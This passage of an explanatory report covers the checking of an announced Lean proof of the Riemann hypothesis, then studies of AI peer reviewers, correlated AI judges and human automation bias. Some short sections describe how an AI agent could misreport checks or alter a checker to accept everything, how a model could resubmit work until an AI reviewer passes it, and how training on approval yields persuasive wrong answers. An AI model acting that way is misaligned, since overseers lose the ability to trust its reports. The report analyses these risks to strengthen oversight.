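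The statement isn't too weak either, because its two exceptions cover only the negative even numbers and 1, so they don't exclude any other zero. The remaining risk is that `riemannZeta` is the wrong function. Mathlib contains proofs that it equals the sum above whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, only one function has both properties, so readers don't have to rely on the details of the construction. The definition was also public before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

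The archive proves four more theorems. One restates the hypothesis, and three extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. The statements of these three came with the archive, so they needed a fresh reading. One Dirichlet L-function, (1 − 2⁻ˢ)ζ(s), is zero at s = 0, so two of the statements cover only points whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. They would be false if they included 0. All five theorems and their definitions come to about twenty lines.

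### The checks and their results

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published a list of checks run at MIT. These had finished by 22:05 UTC on the day of the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules (Lean files) | No errors |
| List the axioms behind the five theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Compare 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical, byte for byte |
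| Run every compiled module through Lean's kernel again | All accepted |
| Run nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
| Run con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| Compare the five statements using con-leche | All five match |
| Run lean4lean on the compiled modules, one at a time | All accepted, five of them on a second attempt |

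The first standard axiom treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof choose an element from any nonempty type, and the third lets it treat related objects as equal. The list contained no other axioms, so the proof had no gaps and did not rely on compiled programs.

The exported proof is a file of about 61.6 gigabytes in Lean's core language, which people can check without running any code from the archive. According to Lean's documentation, comparator also exports the intended statements and tests whether everything they use is the same in both exports. Without this test, an easier definition of `riemannZeta` in the archive could have gone unnoticed. Comparator and con-leche both confirmed that the theorem was Mathlib's.

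Some programs gave no verdict at first, though none of them found an invalid step. The copies of con-leche and con-ron supplied with Lean 4.36.0 declined the proof because it uses a kind of type they didn't support, whose values can contain functions that return values of the same type. A newer version of con-leche supports it and accepted the proof. The supplied copy of lean4lean couldn't read files from the older Lean version in which Alpöge's archive was written, so Sutherland built one that could. This copy reached its step limit on five modules and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit, which gives the checker more time but doesn't change which proof steps it allows.

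The archive was for Lean 4.33.1, and Lean's notes on 4.34.0 had listed fixes for three ways to prove False. Acceptance by the 4.33.1 kernel alone would therefore have been weaker evidence than acceptance by several checkers, one of which had a soundness proof.

The communities' announcement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported file. But according to Maier, the documented runs of that kernel on the full export were still unfinished on the morning of November 22, because the kernel uses only one thread. Someone else may have finished a run earlier. Either way, the same kernel had already accepted every compiled module, and no checker had rejected the proof.

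### Claude on both sides

Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Rubinstein repeated the main ones at the University of Waterloo, also with Claude Code (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Claude had also written con-leche and its soundness proof under Breitner's supervision. So the same family of models helped to make the proof, write one of its checkers and run the checks.

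An agent that runs a check could report success for a run that crashed, give the checker the wrong file, or change the checker so that it accepts everything. It could do the first two by mistake. A reader who simply believed Sutherland's page on November 20 was therefore trusting Sutherland and, to some extent, Claude.

But other people could repeat the work. Sutherland published the exported proof with its hash, which would change if anyone altered the file. People who built the archive themselves could compare hashes to check whether they had the same export, and by the time of the announcement, dozens had done so and obtained the same file. Sutherland also gave the exact commands for checking the proof. Sceptics can run them without permission from Anthropic or MIT, though they may have to rent a computer, because Comparator needs roughly 100 gigabytes of memory and con-leche about 50.

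A matching hash shows that two people have the same file, but the checkers have to establish that the proof in it is valid. Some of the people who repeated the work probably used AI agents, as Rubinstein did, so their reports may not be fully independent. However, anyone can run the commands and read the result without an agent. A reader who distrusts con-leche because Claude wrote it can ignore its result and still use the results from nanoda, lean4lean and Lean's kernel.

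The table follows the chain from the meaning of the theorem to the published reports.

| What people trusted | Who or what checked it | What would have exposed a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib's statement means the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory | A reader finding a missing case or a wrong definition |
| The Mathlib files were genuine | Byte-for-byte comparison with the official copies | Any difference |
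| The archive proves that statement | Comparator and con-leche | A mismatch in the statement or a definition it uses |
| The proof uses no extra assumptions | Lean's list of axioms | A fourth axiom |
| Every step is valid | Lean's kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche | A rejection by any of them |
| Lean's logic is consistent | con-leche's soundness proof, which relies on set theory | A contradiction in Lean's logic |
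| Compilers and computers worked properly | Checkers in different languages, on different machines | Conflicting results |
| The exported file came from Alpöge's archive | Dozens of separate builds | A different hash |
| Sutherland and Claude Code reported the results correctly | People who repeated the checks | A run with a different result |

The table omits Claude's mathematical judgement because nobody had to rely on it to accept the theorem. The first row depends on human judgement, and the row on Lean's logic depends on belief in set theory. The other rows depend on programs that people can inspect and rerun.

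### An objection about empty definitions

In a manuscript dated the day of the release, J. L. Nielsen called the proof invalid because some of its geometric objects satisfy their conditions vacuously. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* responds with an independent build and an audit of what the theorems depend on.

Suppose a proof defines "good" so that every number is good, and then proves that 7 is good. That lemma is useless but does no harm, because later steps can use only what the definition provides. If a later step depends on 7 being prime, the kernel will reject it. An empty condition is dangerous when it weakens the final statement, or when the theorem assumes something impossible, as one of the SP1 theorems did. Neither applies here, because the final statement uses only Mathlib's definitions and the theorem makes no extra assumptions.

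### What other claims lack

Unlike most claims, the Riemann hypothesis has a short statement that many experts had already examined. By contrast, stating the classification of finite simple groups takes thousands of lines of definitions.

The proof also received exceptional attention. Volunteers answered Buzzard's four questions about it within a day, while many of OpenAI's October papers still had no answers after a month. Anyone can get the tools for a thorough check, but a less famous result may be checked only once, by an agent whose report nobody confirms.

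### Explaining the proof

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* points out that the proof was certified before there was an explanation that people could follow. By early December, mathematicians understood the outline but still had no complete written proof.

Bartosz Naskręcki's online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into a hard estimate and two more familiar steps. If ζ had a zero with real part 0.7, a certain weighted sum over the primes up to x would repeatedly reach sizes close to x⁰·⁷. The hard estimate keeps a combination of such sums below a bound only slightly larger than x⁰·⁵ over long ranges of x, which rules out the zero. The zeros are symmetric, so a zero with real part 0.3 would imply one with real part 0.7 and is ruled out too. Lean has checked the later steps separately, assuming the hard estimate.

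On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Sernau described the new proof as "a rewriting" (quoted in *Pruned or Rewritten?*, 2026), so it needed its own checks. Rubinstein ran comparator on it, and after five hours all six kernels, including the official one, had accepted it. The computers at Waterloo did not allow comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland's runs with the sandbox gave the same result.

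The five statements are identical to the originals, but the shorter proof uses a different version of Mathlib. According to Artificial Wasteland, Sutherland found that some lower-level definitions differ and had not formally checked that the two versions are equivalent. This small gap between the two releases doesn't affect the checks on either one.

The 76,000 lines of Lean don't explain the proof. Rubinstein worked with Claude and two other AI systems to write a 265-page draft in the style of ordinary number theory. It reduces the hard estimate to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. On December 1, Jack Thorne gave a talk about the proof in Cambridge, which hundreds of mathematicians attended (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). A day later, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that leaves out the proof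 of one arithmetic bound.

Rubinstein's draft and Holtz's paper both omit part of the proof of the hard estimate, so readers who want the complete proof still have to read the Lean code. Rubinstein's draft may also differ from that code in places, as OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof differed from its Lean version.

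## How well AI reviewers find errors

Unlike the Riemann proof, most research has no certificate that a program can check. A psychology paper might use the wrong statistical test or draw a conclusion that its data don't support. Someone has to read the paper and judge whether it does, and AI models now do some of this reviewing.

### Planting errors in real papers

Nobody knows how many errors an ordinary paper contains, so the share that a reviewer finds can't be measured. In a *planted-error study*, researchers add known errors to real papers, have reviewers read the altered versions, and calculate the *detection rate*, which is the share of planted errors that the reviews report.

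*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of them, and the worst, a commercial service called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader can't rule out that they tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. A reviewer has to know what a complete paper would contain to catch an omission, because there is no wrong sentence to find.

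Litvak did not count false alarms, so the study can't show how much of a review is worth reading. The two versions of GPT-5.5 that caught the most errors also made the most comments, 512 and 704 on ten papers. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments in total. An editor who wanted to see all 93 errors they caught would have to read about 360 comments per paper, many of them duplicates and an unknown number wrong.

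Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did measure false alarms, by giving the reviewers clean copies of papers as well as copies with planted errors. They planted 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. The best of the twelve systems found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. The instructions made a large difference, as these detection rates for the astrophysics papers show.

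| Reviewer | One-sentence request | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |
| Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.8% | 61.0% |

Claude Code can run programs and download papers, but when asked in one sentence for a referee report, it only read the paper and replied. With detailed instructions, it wrote 21 Python scripts to check numbers and formulas in the astrophysics papers. Readers can rerun such scripts, so they don't have to rely on the model's judgement for that part of the review.

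Claude Code never downloaded a cited paper, even with detailed instructions. Skepthical, a system built by Zubeldia and colleagues, has to read the cited papers. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, possibly because the models had already been trained on that literature.

For most systems, fewer than 10% of the comments on clean copies were clearly false. Comments about mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. However, AI models made many of the judgements about which comments were false and which reviews had found a planted error. A person checked the judgements about planted errors for one paper. Litvak also used an AI model to match comments to errors, with some spot checks, so these measurements of AI reviewers partly depend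 on AI judgement.

A third study found much lower detection rates. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open models on 145 errors, each of which contradicted something else in the paper. The models found 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when instructed to cross-check the paper's claims. On a ten-point scale, they gave every group of papers an average score between 7.0 and 8.1, including one that human reviewers had given 3.4. When the models were given only a paper's text, half of their reviews still described its figures.

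*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) points out that a limit measured on one model is "evidence about that model on that date". Alharbi's numbers therefore don't describe current leading models. They do show that a model can write a fluent, detailed review after checking very little, so the quality of the writing is a poor guide to how well the model checked the work.

### What experts thought of AI reviews

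In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

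| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human is statistically clear. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit and made about nine on average. Kim and colleagues call this a stricter bar for AI, but the limit may also have helped the AI reviewers by letting them leave out their weaker points.

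The scientists' comments explain many of the false criticisms. The AI reviewers often failed to account for a field's normal practices. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing details that researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, routinely keep internal. The AI reviewers also reported things as missing that were in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on air pollution for not correcting a known bias, but the authors had described their correction and given its equation, so they could refute the criticism by pointing to the page.

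The AI reviewers read the code that authors submitted, which one of the scientists admitted to rarely doing. No human reviewer had made about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms, and 82% of those were correct.

Missed problems are harder to count, but comparing AI reviews with human ones gives some indication. The three AI reviewers together raised only 59% of the human criticisms that the scientists had rated correct, significant and well supported.

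The AI reviewers' criticisms also overlapped more than the human reviewers' did. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another reviewer of the same paper, and an AI model judged whether the two made the same point. They did in 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers and 3% of the pairs from two human reviewers. Part of this gap arises because the AI reviewers' lists were shorter. Two reviewers who make the same five points match in 5 of 25 pairs, or 20%, while two who make the same ten points match in 10 of 100, or 10%. After a rough adjustment for average list length, a criticism by one AI reviewer had about 0.9 matches in another AI's review, still three times the 0.3 for human reviewers.

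### AI reviews for a whole conference

In 2025, the organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that producing all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The AI reviews gave no scores and didn't replace any human reviewer.

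Biswas and colleagues used 783 planted errors to test a review system based on OpenAI's GPT-5. The system examined each paper in five stages, including one for correctness and one for significance, then drafted a review, compared the draft with the paper and revised it. It found 63.9% of the errors, compared with 42.9% for the same kind of review from a single prompt. The stage that examined significance found 53% of the planted errors about significance, but the final reviews mentioned only 45%. Anyone who read only the final review could not have known about the errors the system had found but left out.

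Authors and reviewers returned 5,834 survey responses, each about one AI or human review. They rated the AI reviews higher than the human reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest difference was for identifying technical errors, where the AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher on a scale from −2 to 2. But they also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors themselves and dwelt more on minor issues. Of those who answered questions about the AI reviews, 54% found them useful and 20% did not. Among the reviewers and organisers, 49% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed.

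The survey was voluntary and measured opinions. An author can tell whether a reported error is real, but neither the author nor the other reviewers can mark down an AI review for missing an error that they also missed.

A second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then checked the finished reviews for offensive or biased language, missing sections, ethical concerns and anything that revealed the authors' names, and people inspected the reviews it flagged. Because o4-mini never received the papers, it couldn't check whether the criticisms were right. Only GPT-5 compared each review with its paper, when it checked its own draft.

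### Why nine judges can be worth two

If one AI reviewer isn't reliable enough, people can ask several and take a vote. How much this helps depends on r, the correlation between two reviewers' errors, averaged over all pairs. It is 0 if one reviewer's mistake on an item makes the other's no more likely, and 1 if they are always wrong on the same items.

For n independent judges, the variance of the average error is v/n, where v is the variance for one judge. With correlation r, it is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The number of *effective votes* is the number of independent judges whose average would vary just as much:

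effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges count as nine independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), and as one vote if their errors are perfectly correlated (r = 1). At r = 0.44, they count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation hardly helps, because the effective number of votes can never exceed 1/r, here about 2.3.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed,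 they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

Some of these pairs are ambiguous, so an answer marked wrong may be defensible. But the correlation was just as high on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the correct choice is more definite. The nine models' majority vote was right 92.7% of the time on that test, while the best single model was right 95.5% of the time.

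Two later studies applied the same formula. *SynthAVE* (2026) used AI judges to check labels for online shopping data, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small open models with leading ones.

| Judges | Number | r | Effective votes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from seven families, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
| The same models, RewardBench | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 | Kohli |
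| Models with various prompts, shopping data | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | *SynthAVE* |
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | Hossain and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |

The last row gives the most reason to doubt that better models will solve the problem. These three models come from different companies, and each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors overlapped the most. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. One possible reason is that some of the test's official answers are wrong, since accurate judges would all be marked wrong on those questions. Hossain and colleagues don't identify the cause.

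A panel with more effective votes is more independent but not necessarily more accurate. A panel of eleven strong and weak models had 3.8 effective votes, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time. The three leading models together had only 1.4 effective votes but were right more often (93.3%).

Philipp suggested using models from different families to check the verification farm's specifications. The evidence partly supports this idea. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. But Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the three most similar pairs in that study each combined models from different families. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company.

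These results are consistent with Litvak's, where pooling the systems raised the catch from 71 to 93 errors in 100, because an error there counted as caught if any one system reported it, rather than by vote. A single reviewer with a different blind spot could therefore add a lot, though pooling also produced more comments to read. Shared blind spots still limited the gain. If the eleven systems had missed errors independently and all errors had been equally hard, they would all have missed the same one about once in 6,500 cases, but they all missed seven in 100.

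### Whether models favour their own work

Correlation matters most when the reviewer is the same model as the author. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written each. To account for answer quality, they compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. Revealing which model wrote each answer made the bias slightly smaller.

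Models may prefer their own answers because they repeat their mistakes when judging, not because they recognise their own writing. A model that wrongly classes a drug as safe will recommend it, and will then approve any answer that does the same. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation on older models. They took questions that a judge model had got wrong and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer. The judge often still preferred the wrong answer to the better one. On average, poor judgement on hard questions accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

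Other studies suggest that some real favouritism remains but varies. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found favouritism even when judges had to follow a detailed list of criteria, and more of it when a judge recognised its own output. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found signs that models built on Alibaba's Qwen favour one another. But in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), only eight of 20 models favoured their own output, while nine marked it down and three did neither.

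Whether the cause is favouritism or a shared mistaken belief, a model tends to approve mistakes it would have made itself. Hiding the author's identity can help only against favouritism, so countering a mistaken belief requires a reviewer that doesn't share it.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of conference papers and reviews. AI-assisted reviews were more lenient to weak papers in general. Because more of the AI-assisted papers were weak, these reviews seemed especially generous to them, but this apparent favouritism disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared papers of similar quality. Reviews written entirely by AI hardly distinguished good papers from bad ones.

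### Ordinary errors and errors that survive review

Planted-error studies are good for comparing reviewers and showing which kinds of error they miss. They don't give the share of real errors a reviewer would find, because nobody knows how common each kind is. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of arithmetic slips and 10% of missing disclosures. It would catch 82% of all errors if nine in ten were slips and the rest were missing disclosures, but 18% if those proportions were reversed.

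The studies are even less informative when an author keeps revising until the reviewer accepts the paper. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80% of faulty papers. An AI model that submits one faulty paper has a 20% chance of getting it accepted. If it submits ten faulty versions, each with the same independent chance, the probability that at least one is accepted rises to 89%. In practice, the reviewer detects some kinds of fault more reliably than others, so the papers that get through will mostly contain the kinds it misses. A sound proof checker would reject every invalid proof, however many the model submitted.

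AI reviewers can also respond to style. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on more and less confidently worded versions of 504 conference papers, and all six tended to score the more confident versions higher. A model that revises its papers to raise the score could therefore learn to sound more certain without correcting any errors.

Litvak's study gives a small indication of how much the selection of errors matters. The first set of planted errors was so easy that it soon stopped being a useful test of the models. Litvak then made the errors harder over several rounds, and the best system scored 71 on the final set. An author with access to the reviewer could search in the same way for errors it misses, and could run many more rounds. Biswas and colleagues kept their exact prompts secret to make such targeting harder.

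## Experiments on people who check with AI help

An AI review is often only advice, and a person makes the final decision. The number of errors that get through then depends on what that person would have found alone and what they do when the AI is wrong.

### What reviewers miss on their own

In 1998, William Baxt and colleagues reported an experiment in emergency medicine. They gave reviewers a made-up manuscript with ten major errors, and the 203 people who reviewed it found about a third of the errors. Sixty-eight percent of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

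Reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, did about as well. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers added nine major errors to each of three papers. More than 400 people reviewed each paper, and on average they found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine errors. *The Peer Review Process* recounts another experiment, from 1998, in which no reviewer found more than five of eight planted errors.

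The best AI reviewers have found around 70% of planted errors, but these figures come from different papers with different errors, so they aren't directly comparable. They still suggest that an AI assistant could help people without being very reliable itself.

### Following wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice and disregard evidence against it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation. One explanation is that people have limited attention and devote less of it to looking for signs that a machine is wrong when they expect it to be right. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) attributes this explanation to Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey.

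In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists use a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting a rating for each mammogram, but the system was simulated. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

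| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All the radiologists received suggestions, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions helping them rather than wrong ones misleading them. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem because its nine readers judged the same brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers saw nothing suspicious in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers saw nothing suspicious in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

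Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

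Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

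In practice, the harm also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, but good systems can make far fewer errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

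AI advice can mislead people in some cases and still help them on average. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians questions about skin diseases. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

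*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In another trial, from 2026, AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians with AI were not clearly better than the AI by itself.

### Finding planted bugs with an AI critic

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports OpenAI's test of whether AI critiques help people find errors in programs. The researchers trained a model called CriticGPT to point out problems in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, choosing bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed. Other contractors then reviewed the code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each example.

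CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors working alone. Contractors who started from its comments, which they could delete, edit or add to, caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. They often deleted comments but seldom added any, so they were better at removing false alarms than at finding bugs CriticGPT had missed.

A later experiment, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), looked at how developers use AI code reviews. The researchers planted 48 problems, ranging from faulty logic to misleading documentation, in 12 small programs. Twenty-nine developers reviewed the programs, sometimes alone and sometimes starting from a review by GPT-4. They kept 89% of the problems GPT-4 reported, and mostly looked at the parts of the code it had pointed to. With its help they found a larger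 number of minor problems, but not of serious ones.

The developers didn't save time either. In a third condition, Tufano and colleagues gave them a review that identified every planted problem and told them that AI had written it. Reviewing with its help still took as long as reviewing alone, because the developers had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Scientists also report losing time to checking. In a survey cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, 46% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

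False alarms add to this work. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested AI reviewers that had to explain each bug and propose a fix. These reviewers accepted only 0.8% of faulty programs but rejected 16% of correct ones. If ten programs in 100 were faulty, developers would get about 14 false alarms and ten correct warnings. They could at least run the program's tests on each proposed fix. Reviewers that gave only a verdict caught almost as many faulty programs, but developers would have had to find the bugs themselves.

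### Answers trained to win approval

In these experiments, none of the code under review came from a model trained to get past the reviewer. But many AI models learn partly from human ratings, and this training makes highly rated answers more likely, including wrong answers that look right to the raters.

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the effect of training a model on human approval. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge either the model's answers to questions about a text or short programs it had written. The training barely improved the model's accuracy, but it made people accept wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. After training, the wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests people tried.

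People might have caught more of these errors with more time, and the models are now old. But whichever model is used, training selects whatever the raters approve, including errors they tend to miss. Training against a sound proof checker doesn't have this effect.

### Summaries that claim too much

A critique at least refers to a passage that the reader can look up, but people usually read a summary instead of the original.

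In a 2025 study, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original scientific texts, looking for claims that were broader in the summary. For example, a paper might report that a treatment reduced pain in the patients studied, while the summary says that the treatment reduces pain. Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, though some prompts explicitly asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by people.

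Newer models may do better or worse. The study also compared texts and did not test whether readers notice the difference. They are unlikely to notice it from the summary alone, because "the treatment reduces pain" is an ordinary sentence. Checking the paper would reveal the problem, but doing this for every claim would use up much of the time the summary saved.

### Evidence to check and verdicts to accept

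These results suggest that AI help should work better when it points people to something they can check than when it tells them what to conclude. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this directly at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They asked people to judge whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning, and gave a verdict and a confidence score.

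Separate groups saw different parts of this output. The table covers the 280 sentences about which the assistant was least confident, and gives changes relative to people who had no help. Those people were more accurate on these sentences than the assistant alone, which was right about only 60% of them.

| What people saw | Their accuracy when the assistant was right | Their accuracy when it was wrong |
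|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | Rose from 71.3% to 79.3% | No clear change (61.5% to 64.0%) |
| Verdict | Rose | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence score | Rose | Fell |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | Rose to 86% | Fell |
| Two opposing arguments, with evidence | No clear change | No clear change |

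Only search results with quotations clearly improved people's accuracy overall. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the assistant was right, but losses when it was wrong offset this gain. The quotations were guaranteed to match the web pages word for word, so people had to trust the assistant's choice of passages but not its accuracy in reporting them.

Jain and colleagues got the best results by accepting the assistant's verdict when it was confident and having people judge the other sentences using search results and quotations. With those people's judgments decided by majority vote, this method was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. In a later round, when the participants had more practice, quotations no longer helped, and the full output with verdict and confidence score made them less accurate than having no help.

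Explanations had a different effect in an experiment with 101 American radiologists. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave them 20 cases with scans. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A diagnosis without reasoning, or a ranked list of five possibilities, did not clearly improve accuracy. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in about 30% of cases if they saw the diagnosis alone or with reasoning, but in 80% if they saw the ranked list.

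The difference may be because radiologists can compare each step of the reasoning with the scan. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%). Reasoning had no significant benefit in the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that reading the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors.

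Citations can also make a wrong answer more convincing, even though they look like something to check. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether the sources supported the AI's answer. In 48 cases, a physician had the right answer and the AI contradicted it with a wrong one. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so some questions in the second group may have been harder.

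Pointing people to the right question isn't always enough either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. GPT-4 also wrote half the freelancers a list of things to look up. For one translation question, the list included the exact meanings of the two Lojban words that differed between the options.

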